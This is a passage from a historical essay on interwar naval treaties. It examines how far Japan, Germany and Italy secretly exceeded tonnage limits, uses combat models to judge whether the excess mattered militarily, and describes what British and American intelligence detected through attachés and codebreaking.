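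The American negotiators did not accept that the ratio should follow from Japan's needs. In a telegram, the U.S. Department of State argued that existing strength, counting ships under construction, was nearer 10 to 5, so 10 to 6 was "very liberal". *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, in The National Interest, recounts that Katō, the Japanese navy minister, wanted something in return for accepting the lower ratio. The freeze on Pacific fortifications was probably worth nearly as much to Japan as the ten points between 60 and 70 per cent. If Japan had obtained 70 per cent but the Americans had built a main base 1,000 miles closer, the American fleet would have lost only 20 per cent of its strength on the way and arrived with eight against seven, a lead of 14 per cent. Under the actual treaty it would have arrived with seven against six, a lead of about 17 per cent.

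This did not satisfy everyone in the Japanese navy. Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, describes growing opposition to arms limitation among officers of the Naval General Staff through the 1920s. Yet by 1936 Japan was close to 70 per cent in overall tonnage. It had gained the ten points without a breach because the United States had not built its cruisers and destroyers up to the treaty limits. Japanese leaders were still reasoning from the ratio just before the war. On 1 November 1941 the navy minister, Shimada, told them that the navy had a very good chance of intercepting and beating the American fleet "with the present power ratio", according to ibiblio's *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*. He was less confident about a war that went into its third year.

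### Fifteen ships or ten

After the 1930 London treaty, the United States and Britain each had fifteen battleships and Japan had nine, according to Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019). Under Lanchester's square law, a fleet's strength is proportional to the square of its number of ships, so each Japanese battleship would have had to be 2.78 times (225/81) as effective as an American or British one for Japan's fleet to equal either of the others.

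That calculation assumes all fifteen ships are available to fight. Some ships are always in dock, and both Britain and the United States had another ocean to guard. In December 1941, only eight of the seventeen American battleships were at Pearl Harbor. If the stronger side can send only ten ships, its fighting strength falls from 225 to 100, and the weaker side's nine ships need to be only 1.23 times as effective to match it.

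The table shows how many ships the stronger side would have left after destroying all nine. The effectiveness figures are invented for illustration.

| Effectiveness of each of the nine ships (opponents = 1) | Left from fifteen | Left from ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 12.0 | 4.4 |
| 1.15 | 11.5 | 2.6 |
| 1.20 | 11.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.25 | 11.1 | None, and one of the nine survives |

With a 20 per cent improvement on the violator's side, the winner loses less than one extra ship if the violator faces fifteen ships, but the improvement nearly decides the battle if it faces ten. Whether a violation was militarily significant therefore depends partly on where the victim's other ships were, which is unrelated to the violation itself.

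Effectiveness is the product of fighting power and staying power, so a ship only 11 per cent better in both is 23 per cent more effective. But a few ships that break the limits do not improve a fleet by much. MacKay shows that the law holds for a mixed force if one uses the average effectiveness of its units. If two of the nine ships are 20 per cent more effective and the other seven are ordinary, the average rises by only 4 per cent.

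Lanchester was especially worried about dividing a fleet. If Britain had to keep its battleships in two equal groups that an enemy could attack one after the other, it would need about 40 per cent more ships to be as safe as with a single fleet. That is a far larger disadvantage than a rival could create with a little hidden armour. "Ambush and decrease" was meant to have a similar effect by attacking part of the American fleet before the rest.

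### What extra tons buy

A ship's effectiveness is not proportional to its tonnage. Chase asked whether a given stock of guns, armour and engines should go into one ship or two. By the square law, the single ship had to have twice the attacking and defensive strength of each smaller ship to equal the pair. Chase thought it might carry twice the guns, but doubted that it could be twice as hard to put out of action, since it was easier to hit and not twice as safe against underwater attack. Damage records from the Second World War support this doubt. Hughes cites Richard Humphrey's finding that the number of bombs and torpedoes needed to sink or disable a ship increased much less than in proportion to its displacement.

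These comparisons are between whole ships, though, and a treaty violation adds weight to a ship that already has its hull, engines and crew. If the builders of a hypothetical 35,000-ton battleship with 10,000 tons of armour added 2,000 tons of armour, the ship would be about 6 per cent heavier but have 20 per cent more armour. In practice some of the added weight would have to go into a larger hull to carry the rest. A navy that hid the extra weight could also build as many ships as before, while one that declared it would have to build fewer under a cap on total tonnage.

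A small amount of armour can matter more than these percentages suggest if it takes the ship past a threshold. At short range a shell flies fairly flat and hits a ship's side, while at long range it comes down steeply on the deck. There may be a band of ranges in between, called the immunity zone, where a given gun can penetrate neither the side nor the deck. Zimm gives a designers' rule of thumb that an extra third of an inch of deck armour extended the outer edge of this zone by about 1,000 yards. Adding that much steel to a protected deck of 40,000 square feet (an illustrative figure) would add about 240 tons, less than 1 per cent of the weight of a 35,000-ton battleship.

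In the Naval War College's tables, for example, the American *West Virginia* had no immunity zone against the 16-inch guns of the Japanese *Mutsu*, because its side armour was safe only beyond 22,000 yards and its deck only within 20,000. *Mutsu* was safe from *West Virginia* between 22,000 and 34,000 yards. By the designers' rule, another inch of deck armour would have given *West Virginia* a narrow immunity zone. Some of the college's figures for Japanese armour were wrong, in places by as much as three inches, so these zones show what American officers believed more than what would have happened in battle.

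Gun range had an even larger effect. In the 1920s Captain Joseph Reeves, who headed the college's tactics department, calculated that the British battle fleet had three to six times the fighting strength of the American one at ranges between 24,000 and 30,000 yards, largely because British guns reached further. Comparing the fleets' tonnage would not have revealed this gap. His calculation helped persuade Congress to pay for disputed modifications that increased the elevation of the American guns.

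A faster fleet could also choose the range. The college credited the slowest Japanese battleship with nearly three knots more than the slowest American one. Japan could therefore keep the battle at long range, where its thicker decks helped, or withdraw. The Americans accepted this because they expected to be advancing, and the Japanese would have to come close to stop them.

The college combined these factors by multiplying a ship's "life", the number of penetrating 14-inch hits it could take, by its hitting power, which was the rate of fire times the percentage of hits times the damage per hit. Zimm reconstructs the calculation for fifteen American battleships against ten Japanese, counting the *Hiei*, which Japan had demilitarised under the 1930 treaty and later restored. Numbers alone would give the Americans an advantage of 2.25 to 1. With armour and guns included, it was about 4 to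 1 at the ranges the Americans preferred, between 13,000 and 22,000 yards, and about 2 to 1 beyond 25,000.

Zimm infers from the 4 to 1 figure that the Americans would have suffered only one sixteenth of the Japanese losses. This seems to square the numbers twice, since the 4 to 1 ratio already includes their square. Under Lanchester's equations, a side with a 4 to 1 advantage loses about 13 per cent of its fleet and still wins a crushing victory. The reconstruction for April 1942, after Pearl Harbor, is closer to the ten-ship case. With a 30 per cent penalty for distance, the American advantage was a little over 1.5 to 1 at the preferred ranges and almost disappeared at others, so an extra 20 per cent on every Japanese ship would have mattered.

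The college also compared single ships, and opposing ships normally scored within 10 per cent of each other. A foreign ship that scored 20 per cent higher caused serious concern and often led the navy to modernise its own ships or reconsider its designs, though the navy was seeking money and so had an incentive to be easily alarmed. Britain's *Nelson*, which was legal, scored 1.8 against the best American battleship at some ranges.

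All these calculations used averages and left out lucky hits, such as a shell that explodes a magazine or a torpedo that jams a rudder. They also assumed good shooting conditions, although in the college's own games the penalties for smoke, turns and rough seas commonly cut a ship's accuracy by 50 to 90 per cent. Most battleships carried about 100 shells or fewer for each main gun, enough for two hours' firing at 26,000 yards, and the Americans did not expect to destroy a fleet at that range before they ran out. If dusk or a lack of shells ends a battle early, neither superior numbers nor illegal armour has its full effect.

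### When the first blow decides

The square law describes ships wearing each other down gradually, but torpedoes and aircraft do much of their damage at once. Chase recognized this about torpedoes in 1902 and advised the side with weaker guns to use them as early as possible, since a sudden loss changes the calculated result most when it comes early in the battle.

Hughes developed the salvo model for fighting of this kind. Suppose A ships each launch α accurate shots, each of the B defending ships stops y of them, and a defender can take s hits before it is out of action. Then

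ships lost by the second fleet = (αA − yB) / s,

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of the whole fleet. A matching equation gives the first fleet's losses. The result depends heavily on whether the two salvos cross or one side fires first.

Hughes estimates from the carrier battles of 1942 that one carrier's aircraft could put about one enemy carrier out of action. If three carriers fight two and strike first, they disable both opponents and lose nothing. If the two strike first, only one of the three is left to face them. If both sides strike at the same time, the larger fleet wins but loses two carriers, whereas under the square law it would lose only about three quarters of one.

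Finding the enemy first could therefore be worth more than a moderate advantage in numbers or quality. A U.S. Naval Institute (1991) article gives Midway as the obvious example and notes that battleships could not have won that way, because they had to come within range of the enemy's guns to use their own. In a hypothetical example with identical missile ships, Armstrong (2013), *The Salvo Combat Model with a Sequential Exchange of Fire*, calculates that one ship firing first is worth 1.74 ships firing second. Applied to the carrier battle of the Coral Sea in 1942, the model suggests that striking first would have helped the Americans more than an extra carrier.

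The treaties did not limit scouting or torpedo quality. The more a war depended on first strikes, the less an extra thousand tons in a battleship was likely to matter. Extra toughness still had some value. Hughes argues that staying power is the quality least affected by poor tactics, since it helps even a ship whose commander is surprised.

### The same violation against a retaliatory force

A nuclear example, with invented numbers, shows how different the calculation is with assured retaliation. Suppose a government judges that 200 warheads surviving a first strike would deter any attack, and it keeps 1,000 on submarines that the enemy cannot find. If the enemy secretly builds 100 extra warheads, or even 1,100, it still cannot hit the submarines, so the government keeps all 1,000 of its warheads, five times as many as it needs. To threaten this force, the enemy would have to find the submarines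 or build a defence that could stop more than 800 of their warheads.

Now suppose the same 1,000 warheads are in fixed silos, one per silo, and an enemy warhead destroys the silo it is aimed at 85 per cent of the time. If the enemy has only the 900 warheads it declared, it can destroy 765 and leave 235, just enough to deter it. If it also has 100 hidden warheads, a violation of the same size as before, it can destroy 85 more and leave 150, which is too few to deter it.

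Battle fleets were exposed in the same way as the silos. Hughes similarly compares the salvo model with the models that the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency used for nuclear exchanges, which rated a force lower if it carried a large payload but could not survive a first strike. A fleet also had no fixed requirement, like the 200 warheads, that would be enough however much the enemy built. The strength it needed depended on the enemy's, so each improvement in the enemy's ships reduced its margin. With ten ships against nine of equal quality, that margin is 19 per cent of the larger fleet's fighting strength.

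## Ship measurements: how far Japan, Germany and Italy exceeded the limits

Most of the disputed Japanese, German and Italian ships exceeded the treaty limits for individual ships by 10 to 20 per cent. A few were much further over, and some whose weights were falsely declared were under the limit anyway. The evidence for these weights is uneven, so it matters how historians arrived at them.

### Where the weights come from

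The German battleships are the best documented, because the German navy recorded the true and false figures side by side. A memorandum of 18 February 1938, in Harvard Law School Library's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships*, lists the "actual" and "notified" displacement and draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline) for each class. Allied prosecutors submitted it to the Nuremberg court in November 1945. The memorandum's figure of 41,700 tons for the *Bismarck* is close to the 41,673 tons in a technical history of the ship at NavWeaps.

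Japan rated new ships with about two thirds of their fuel and stores aboard, but standard displacement excludes fuel, so the figures for its cruisers have to be converted. According to Weapons and Warfare, the *Nachi*, the first Myōkō-class cruiser finished, weighed 13,338 metric tons in this condition against a design figure of 11,850. The site gives its standard displacement as about 11,250 long tons, which is roughly the planned 10,000 tons scaled up in the same proportion. But that scaling assumes the fuel load grew too, and it had no reason to. If the *Nachi* carried only the planned amount of fuel, its standard displacement was nearer 11,460 long tons.

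The reference page *Takao class heavy cruisers* lists an official figure of 9,850 tons and a trial weight of 12,781 tons. Subtracting the same fuel allowance from the trial weight gives roughly 11,000 tons. The other figures in the table are in long tons and come from later ship histories, and the round ones are approximate.

| Ships | Limit for one ship | Declared | Actual | Per cent above declared | Per cent above limit | Evidence for the actual weight |
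|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myōkō cruisers (Japan) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 11,250–11,460 | 13–15 | 13–15 | Trial weight in Weapons and Warfare |
| Takao cruisers (Japan) | 10,000 | 9,850 | about 11,000 | 12 | 10 | Estimate from the trial weight in *Takao class heavy cruisers* |
| Mogami cruisers (Japan) | 10,000 | 8,500 | about 11,000 | 29 | 10 | Ship histories |
| Carrier *Ryūjō* (Japan) | 27,000 | 7,100 | 7,900 in 1933, 10,400 in 1936 | 11, then 46 | Under | Ship histories |
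| Carrier *Sōryū* (Japan) | 27,000 | 10,050 | 15,900 | 58 | Under | Ship histories |
| Carrier *Hiryū* (Japan) | 27,000 | 10,050 | 17,300 | 72 | Under | Ship histories |
| Deutschland armoured ships (Germany) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,600–12,100 | 6–21 | 6–21 | Ship histories |
| Admiral Hipper cruisers (Germany) | 10,000 | 10,000 | about 14,000 | 40 | 40 | Ship histories |
| Scharnhorst battleships (Germany) | 35,000 | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20 | Under | Navy memorandum, 1938 |
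| Bismarck battleships (Germany) | 35,000 | 35,000 | 41,700–42,600 | 19–22 | 19–22 | Navy memorandum, 1938, and NavWeaps |
| Trento cruisers (Italy) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,300–10,500 | 3–5 | 3–5 | Ship histories |
| Zara cruisers (Italy) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 11,300–11,700 | 13–17 | 13–17 | Ship histories |
| Littorio battleships (Italy) | 35,000 | 35,000 | 40,500–41,000 | 16–17 | 16–17 | Ship histories |

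A ship could weigh much more than its declared tonnage and still be within the limit. The *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* each weighed 5,300 tons more than Germany told Britain, but both were still under the 35,000-ton limit. Japan's Mogami class exceeded its declared weight by more than any other Japanese cruisers, but by less than Germany's Admiral Hipper class. The Mogamis were only about 10 per cent over the limit itself, a smaller excess than that of the Italian Zara class, although Naval Gazing calls them probably the worst violators of the tonnage limit.

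Published figures conflict most over the *Sōryū* and *Hiryū*. Zimm puts both above 18,000 tons, against a listed 10,500, which may be a slip for the usual 10,050. The higher figure seems to include fuel, since the *Sōryū* weighed about 18,800 tons with a normal load aboard and the *Hiryū* 19,930 on trial. Figures above 41,300 tons for the Littorio class are probably in metric tons, which are slightly lighter than long tons.

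### Japan's cruisers

The Myōkō-class cruisers violated the limit both deliberately and accidentally. In 1922 the Japanese naval staff wanted a 10,000-ton cruiser with eight 8-inch guns, eight torpedo tubes and a speed of 35.5 knots. The designer, Captain Hiraga Yuzuru, persuaded the staff to take ten guns, accept a shorter range and give up the torpedoes, which he thought would endanger the ship as much as the enemy. The navy approved his design in August 1923 at exactly 10,000 tons.

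The staff then began adding to the design. It restored the torpedo branch's eight tubes, later increasing them to twelve, and raised the number of smaller guns from four to six. In 1928 the builders added a deckhouse for living space. The staff calculated that these changes would add 500 metric tons. Because the approved design had no weight to spare, the staff knew that the ships would break the treaty.

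The *Nachi* was 988 metric tons heavier than even the revised calculation. About a third of its excess was therefore deliberate, and the rest was an unplanned overrun. Nobody could have worked out this split from the finished ship's weight alone. Japan still declared 10,000 tons, which concealed both parts of the excess.

This gave the navy more torpedoes but a worse ship in other ways. Weapons and Warfare reports that the class floated almost four feet deeper than planned, although the extra weight alone would have lowered a hull of that size by only about two feet. Only six feet of the side armour remained above water amidships, and only one foot at the armour's ends. The navy ran the speed trials at 12,350 metric tons, well below the ships' real trial weight, and even then only two of the four exceeded their designed speed.

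Zimm thinks these cruisers were at least 1,000 tons over the limit and more likely 3,000. The larger figure probably fits them better after Japan rebuilt them. A refit completed in 1940, when Japan was no longer under any limit, brought two of the similar Takao class to 13,400 tons. It widened them by nearly nine feet and doubled their number of torpedo tubes.

Japan also understated the weight of the Mogami class to fit more ships into its total allowance. The 1930 treaty left it no room for more cruisers with 8-inch guns, so it turned to cruisers with 6.1-inch guns. The naval staff calculated that Japan could build 50,955 tons of these by the end of 1936, and planned four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450, a total of 50,900 tons. At their actual weight of about 11,000 tons each, the first four used up 44,000 tons and left too little for a fifth. Japan finished the other two, the *Tone*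 and *Chikuma*, after the treaty had expired.

The *Mogami*-class cruisers carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns in five triple turrets. Their designers made the mountings large enough to take twin 8-inch turrets, and Japanese yards installed these from 1939. No treaty bound Japan by then, and none had forbidden it to design ships for later conversion. The *Tone* and *Chikuma* also received 8-inch guns, so Japan went from twelve heavy cruisers to eighteen by 1940. This was breakout, meaning rapid building beyond a limit after leaving an agreement or in secret. The six additional heavy cruisers were surely worth more to Japan than the thousand or so illegal tons in each earlier one.

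### Carriers, and ships that could become carriers

Japan's smaller carriers were all far below the limit for a single ship, so the limit that affected them was the total of 81,000 tons for all Japanese carriers. Prewar naval yearbooks listed the *Akagi* and *Kaga* at 26,900 tons each, the *Ryūjō* at 7,100, and the *Sōryū* and *Hiryū* at 10,050 each. These add up to exactly 81,000. The navy seems to have started from its allowance and divided what was left among the smaller carriers, assuming it would retire its first carrier, the *Hōshō*, which MacDonald (1962) puts at 7,470 tons.

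With the true weights of the three smaller ships, the total comes to 97,400 tons, a fifth over the allowance. The total was higher still after Japan rebuilt both large carriers in the mid-1930s. When its rebuild finished in 1935, the *Kaga* weighed around 38,000 tons, which exceeded the 33,000 allowed for a converted ship plus the extra 3,000 allowed for protection against aircraft and submarines.

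The *Sōryū* and *Hiryū* are harder to judge. Japan laid them down in November 1934 and July 1936, while the Washington treaty still bound it, but completed them in December 1937 and July 1939, after the 81,000-ton limit had lapsed. Japan more clearly broke the treaty by reporting a false weight, since each party had to report a carrier's planned displacement when it laid the keel.

Japan also built auxiliary ships that it could convert to carriers. The 1930 treaty did not limit naval auxiliaries, such as supply ships, if they were designed for no more than 20 knots and had no means of landing aircraft. The *Taigei*, *Tsurugizaki* and *Takasaki* began as submarine tenders with hulls designed for fairly quick conversion, and all three had become carriers by the end of 1942. The treaty restricted what an auxiliary could be fitted with, but not plans to convert it later. On that reading the plan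 was lawful, though it clearly defeated the purpose of a limit on carriers.

### The *Tomozuru* and the Fourth Fleet

Two accidents showed that Japanese designers had put more on their ships than the hulls could carry. The *Tomozuru*, one of the torpedo boats built under the 600-ton exemption, had three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes. Hideo Kobayashi, an engineer at Yokohama National University, gives the history of the design in *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*. After the launch of the first boat, the *Chidori*, the shipyard found that it was 30 tons heavier than planned and its centre of gravity 30 centimetres too high. Headquarters decided to wait for the trials. In the autumn of 1933, the *Chidori* leaned more than 30 degrees in a moderate turn at 28 knots.

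The navy added bulges to the sides, tested the boat again and accepted it. The *Tomozuru*, with the same changes, entered service on 24 February 1934. Sixteen days later it capsized in rough weather during a night exercise near Sasebo, and 100 men died. It was carrying all its torpedoes but little of the fuel and water that would have added weight low in the hull. The navy then reviewed the stability of its other ships, rebuilt many of them in 1934 and 1935, and revised the designs of those under construction.

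According to Navypedia, the torpedo boats lost more than 60 tons of weapons and gained 98 tons of ballast. The changes slowed them to 28 knots and left them at 600 tons, the most they could weigh without counting against Japan's totals.

On 26 September 1935 a typhoon caught the Fourth Fleet during manoeuvres in the Pacific. Waves broke the bows off two large destroyers, the *Hatsuyuki* and *Yūgiri*, and damaged several other ships, including the *Ryūjō* and *Hōshō*. Kobayashi's *The 4th Fleet incident* reports that two months earlier wrinkles had appeared in the plating of a sister ship, the *Murakumo*, and the officer who investigated concluded that the whole class was too weak. He wanted the navy to reconsider sending these destroyers on the manoeuvres. His superior feared a scandal and had only the *Murakumo* strengthened.

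A five-month inquiry led to a reinforcement programme that lasted until the end of 1938. Workers stripped most of the plating and decks from the smaller ships and replaced welds with rivets in the joints that carried the main stresses. The navy kept the causes of both accidents secret, so it did not have to explain why ships of their official size needed so much strengthening.

The repairs made ships heavier. Destroyers of the damaged class went from about 1,750 tons to about 2,050, above the treaty maximum of 1,850. The *Ryūjō* gained about 2,500 tons between its completion and 1936, although it had four fewer guns by then. The *Hiryū* was designed with a stronger and wider hull than the *Sōryū*. So some of Japan's excess tonnage went into making its ships safe at sea, which other navies' designers had mostly done within the treaty limits. Counting every illegal ton as armour or guns would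 overestimate what Japan gained.

### What Japan built lawfully

Japan laid down the *Yamato* on 4 November 1937, ten months after its last naval limits had expired. At about 63,000 tons, the ship was 80 per cent over the old maximum, and its 18.1-inch guns exceeded the old 16-inch limit. Zimm notes that design work began immediately after Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934. For about two years Japan was planning a ship it could not yet legally build, but the treaties did not forbid design work.

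Any estimate of how much Japan cheated depends on whether it includes the sister battleships *Yamato* and *Musashi*. The twelve cruisers of the Myōkō, Takao and Mogami classes exceeded the limits for single ships by a total of about 13,000 to 14,000 tons. The two battleships exceeded the old battleship limit by a total of some 56,000 tons. Counting them as violations would make Japan's excess look about five times as large, even though Japan's notice of withdrawal had given the other powers two years' warning that such ships were possible.

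Japan could also lawfully make its older battleships heavier, since a clause of the Washington treaty allowed up to 3,000 tons of bulges and deck armour on each. Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* describes how Japan began this work with the *Haruna* in 1924. The *Nagato* may have exceeded the allowance. The treaty listed it at 33,800 tons, which allowed it to reach 36,800, but it weighed roughly 38,500 after a rebuilding that ended in 1936. This is weak evidence of a breach, because the later figure may include subsequent additions and the 1922 rating followed the old Japanese method of measurement.

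### Germany

Until 1935 the Treaty of Versailles limited German armoured ships to 10,000 tons each. Naval Gazing writes in a 2019 article that every German government broke the treaty's naval rules to some extent. Germany laid down the three ships of the Deutschland class between 1929 and 1932, and each was heavier than the one before. At Nuremberg, a defence affidavit gave their total as 30,000 tons. Admiral Erich Raeder, who had commanded the navy, noticed the mistake and had it corrected to about 34,000 tons, an average of 13 per cent over the limit, according to Battleship Bismarck Website's *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials*. Versailles did not define how to measure a ship's tonnage, but this hardly excuses the excess, since standard displacement leaves out fuel and was one of the more lenient measures in use.

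Germany evaded the Versailles ban on submarines differently, through a German design office in The Hague that worked for foreign customers. Yards in Finland, Spain and elsewhere built the boats, and two of the designs became the basis for Germany's own first types. Raeder argued at Nuremberg, in a transcript at the Harvard Law School Library, that this work took place outside Germany and that German designers were free to help foreign yards. He had a case on the wording of the treaty, but only for the work done abroad. Germany began building submarines at home early in 1935, before its naval agreement with Britain, and commissioned the first one eleven days after signing it. The navy could not have done this if it had stopped working on submarines in 1919.

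The *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* began as two more armoured ships in the 1934 budget. Raeder testified that Hitler at first approved 18,000 to 19,000 tons, and that both men knew a third turret would bring this to about 26,000. Hitler wanted the figures kept secret because he hoped for an agreement with Britain. Once Hitler had the agreement, the German naval attaché in London could report the ships openly. *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (Warshipsresearch, 2025) records that the attaché gave their displacement as 26,000 tons on 13 November 1935. The declared figure was more than two and a half times what Versailles had allowed when Germany ordered the ships, and the true figure was 31,300 tons.

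Germany's reason for hiding the extra tonnage is unclear, since it was allowed ships of up to 35,000 tons. It may have done so because France had declared its new *Dunkerque* at 26,500 tons, and Raeder said the German ships were meant to match it. A German ship of 31,300 tons would have looked like an escalation.

According to NavWeaps, the German navy found before construction began that the *Bismarck*'s final design would be far above the 35,000-ton limit. It considered putting the eight 15-inch guns into fewer turrets, using smaller guns, combining the secondary guns with the anti-aircraft guns, and making the armour thinner or less extensive. It rejected all of these and decided to build a ship of about 42,000 tons and lie about its displacement. The extra weight let Germany combine large guns, thick side armour and a speed of 29 knots. One designer, Heinrich Schlüter, thought the side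 armour should reach further below the water, but the ship was already too heavy to change it.

Raeder gave the court a more innocent account. He did not dispute the violation, but said that Germany expected to have very few battleships and wanted to make them as hard to sink as possible. He said the navy therefore added internal walls during construction, and its designers, who had not built a battleship for many years, misjudged the weight. He also said he had not wanted the extra weight, because ships that sat deep in the water had trouble in the shallow mouths of the Elbe, Weser and Jade. Part of this is believable, since Donaldson (2024), in *Tirpitz, Treaties and Transgressions*, finds the same emphasis on survivability in almost all German battleships from the *Nassau* of 1908 to the *Bismarck*.

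But the 1938 memorandum also covers a later class, which Germany had not yet begun to build. It gives the ships' actual displacement as 56,200 tons and proposes telling the British 46,850, 45,000 or 43,000 tons, with a different false draught for each. Since work had not started, mistakes during construction cannot explain the false figures. One department advised against notifying a larger tonnage than Britain, Russia or Japan was likely to publish, so that nobody could blame Germany for an arms race. When the British prosecutor asked Raeder why he had not simply reported that the *Bismarck* and the others had come out heavier, Raeder replied that he could no longer say.

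The false draughts were meant to make the false weights plausible. Germany reported 7.9 metres for the *Bismarck* instead of 8.69. At the reported size and weight, the underwater hull would have filled about 51 per cent of a box with the same length, width and depth. The true figures give 55 per cent, the same as for Britain's *Nelson*. A naval architect could therefore have thought the German hull unusually slender without being able to prove that the ship was heavier than reported. Some British and American naval architects were sceptical.

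Raeder also maintained that Germany never exceeded its total tonnage before the war. His lawyer put the German allowance for capital ships at 183,750 tons, which is 35 per cent of Britain's 525,000 under the Washington treaty. The three armoured ships accounted for about 34,000 tons and the four battleships, at their true weights, for 146,000. The total of 180,000 is just under the allowance, so Germany would have gained no additional ships by lying. But 180,000 tons is within 35 per cent only if British capital ships came to at least 514,000 tons, and the fifteen that Britain had kept after 1930 came to less.

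In June 1938, Britain, Germany and other powers raised the size limit to 45,000 tons. The defence argued that the *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* therefore did not break the limit, since both were below 45,000 tons and still unfinished. That is a fair point about their size, but Germany still had a duty to report it correctly. Its 1937 agreement with Britain allowed it to exceed the limits in certain circumstances, provided it notified the other side. The Nuremberg judgment, in the copy at the French history site PHDN, treated the 20 per cent difference as falsification.

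### Italy

Italy's first treaty cruisers, the *Trento* and *Trieste*, were only slightly overweight. They were very fast, with thin side armour of about 70 millimetres. For the next class, the Zaras, the Italian navy wanted much heavier armour and first asked for 200 millimetres. Its designers concluded that this was impossible on anything near 10,000 tons. The navy settled for 150 millimetres and a speed of 32 knots instead of 35, but the ships still weighed around 11,500 tons. It declared 10,000 tons for each, including the *Gorizia*, whose real weight a British dockyard later had a chance to estimate.

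The Zaras had side armour twice as thick as the Trentos' but weighed about a tenth more. Italy achieved this partly by accepting a lower speed and saving weight on the hull, and partly by exceeding the limit by 1,500 tons. A navy that respected the limit would have had to leave out a good part of the armour.

The *Littorio* and *Vittorio Veneto*, the two battleships that breached the Washington limits, each had nine 15-inch guns, thick side armour and a speed of about 30 knots. Each was more than 5,500 tons overweight. The *Roma* was practically the same ship but not a violation, because Italy laid it down in September 1938, during its two years without a naval treaty. The treaty maximum had risen to 45,000 tons before those two years ended.

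### Britain, the United States and France

Builders could miss their target weight unintentionally. The *Nachi* came out 8 per cent heavier than the naval staff had expected, even after they had allowed for the illegal additions. The first American treaty cruisers finished about 900 tons under the limit because their designers had been too careful. Since unintended errors could be this large, the 3 to 5 per cent excess of the *Trento* and *Trieste* proves little about Italian intentions, and even a 15 per cent excess would need documentary evidence to show intent.

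British ships also grew. The cruiser *Kent* probably weighed about 10,600 tons after its refits in the late 1930s, and the Admiralty probably never told its own government. The battleship *King George V*, designed for 35,000 tons, weighed about 36,700 in 1940, 5 per cent over its design weight. Some lists give the class 39,000 tons or more, but these figures include equipment added later in the war. American battleships of the same generation weighed between 35,000 and 38,000 tons. The limit was 45,000 tons by the time any of these battleships was complete, so the excess broke no rule on size.

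Britain sacrificed firepower to stay near the old limit. It gave the *King George V* 14-inch guns, while Germany and Italy put 15-inch guns on new battleships that were about 4,000 or 5,000 tons heavier. The designers also removed two of the planned twelve guns to make room for more armour. Britain could have had both the twelve guns and the extra armour if it had been willing to build to 41,000 tons.

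France laid down the *Richelieu* in October 1935, while the Washington limit was still in force, and the finished ship displaced about 37,000 tons, 6 or 7 per cent over the limit. France committed a more serious breach in total tonnage. It was allowed to start only 70,000 tons of new battleships before the end of 1936, and it had already begun two of 26,500 tons each, so the *Richelieu* brought the total to 88,000 tons even by declared weights. This open excess of 18,000 tons was larger than the hidden excess of the *Littorio* and *Vittorio Veneto* combined.

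## Intelligence records: what Britain and the United States detected

Most of the records proving that these ships were overweight stayed in their owners' files until after the war. Before then, Britain and the United States had to judge compliance from photographs and what their own officers and codebreakers could find out. They came to suspect some of the worst violations, but they seldom worked out how far over the limit a ship was, which a government needs to know to decide whether a violation is militarily significant.

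### Attachés and dockyard visits

The US Office of Naval Intelligence (ONI) shrank from more than 300 staff in 1918 to 42 in 1920, according to Munson's *ONI and the Washington Naval Conference of 1921-1922*. Its attachés in Tokyo read newspapers and naval journals, talked to travellers and traded information with other foreign services. Publications in Japanese supplied about 95 per cent of the information it sought. Before the Washington conference, ONI admitted that it could not tell how many ships Japan was building. It knew that the Japanese navy ministry made deceptive statements about tonnage, but could not calculate how deceptive they were. After the conference, it took on the task of uncovering violations and assumed that every signatory would try to get around the treaty.

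Attachés could also ask to visit dockyards. *Blinded by the Rising Sun* (Pyke 2016) follows the American reports on one Japanese naval base, Sasebo, through the whole period. In May 1929 the attaché got close enough to the new Myōkō-class cruiser *Haguro* to correct the American drawings of its class. The ship was more than 1,000 tons over the limit, but an accurate drawing of what stood above the water could not show that. During a visit in 1930, the Japanese officer in charge volunteered the pitch of a new destroyer's propellers.

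The last open visit to Sasebo was in February 1931. The next visit came nearly five years later, after Japan had given notice of leaving the Washington treaty, and the attaché reported that "no information of any value was given". In 1937 the yard refused to show its slipways or dry docks. When the attaché listed what ONI already held on Sasebo before that visit, the only photographs were three views of the harbour from 1908. American access was therefore at its worst when Japan was preparing to build without limits, after having been at its best while Japan was building its overweight cruisers.

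### Codebreaking at the conferences

At the Washington conference, American codebreakers read the telegrams in which Tokyo told its delegates the lowest ratio they could accept. This helped Hughes hold out for 60 per cent. The intelligence historian John Ferris doubts that it changed the result. In a commentary published with Webster in *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930*, he points out that the Americans had a strong bargaining position anyway and that *The New York Times* had guessed where Japan would give way.

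Britain had the same opportunity when it hosted the 1930 conference. Its codebreaking agency, the Government Code and Cypher School, solved 397 messages to and from the delegations. It read almost all of the Japanese traffic but had gaps in the American. The French and Italians sent many of their most important messages by diplomatic bag, so the codebreakers could not intercept them.

Even some of the Japanese messages were decrypted too late to be useful. On 14 March the Japanese delegation told its foreign minister that it could probably get no better terms, and the British read this five days later. In a much more hard-line telegram dated 8 February, the navy ministry in Tokyo had called the American position an insult and considered steering the conference towards failure. The British took 34 days to read it, and by then the delegations had already worked out a compromise. According to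 Ferris, the British would have done much the same without either message, though the decrypts gave them more confidence that a deal was possible.

These telegrams were about ratios and bargaining, so they could help a government negotiate a limit but not check whether anyone later kept to it. The long delay with the navy's telegram was a bad sign for verification, since a navy hiding the weight of its ships would presumably use its best ciphers for messages about it.

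Radio interception did once produce precise technical information. In 1936 the Americans intercepted radio messages from the speed trials of the rebuilt battleship *Nagato* and learned that it could make 25 knots, rather than the 23.5 they had assumed. Pyke reports that the US Navy then raised the speed it required of its next battleships to 27 knots.

Herbert Yardley, who had run the American codebreaking operation during the Washington Conference, published a book about it in 1931. In Ferris's view, the revelation discredited the Washington settlement in Japan and cast doubt on the competence and patriotism of the Japanese liberals who had supported arms limitation.

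### Estimating weight from dimensions

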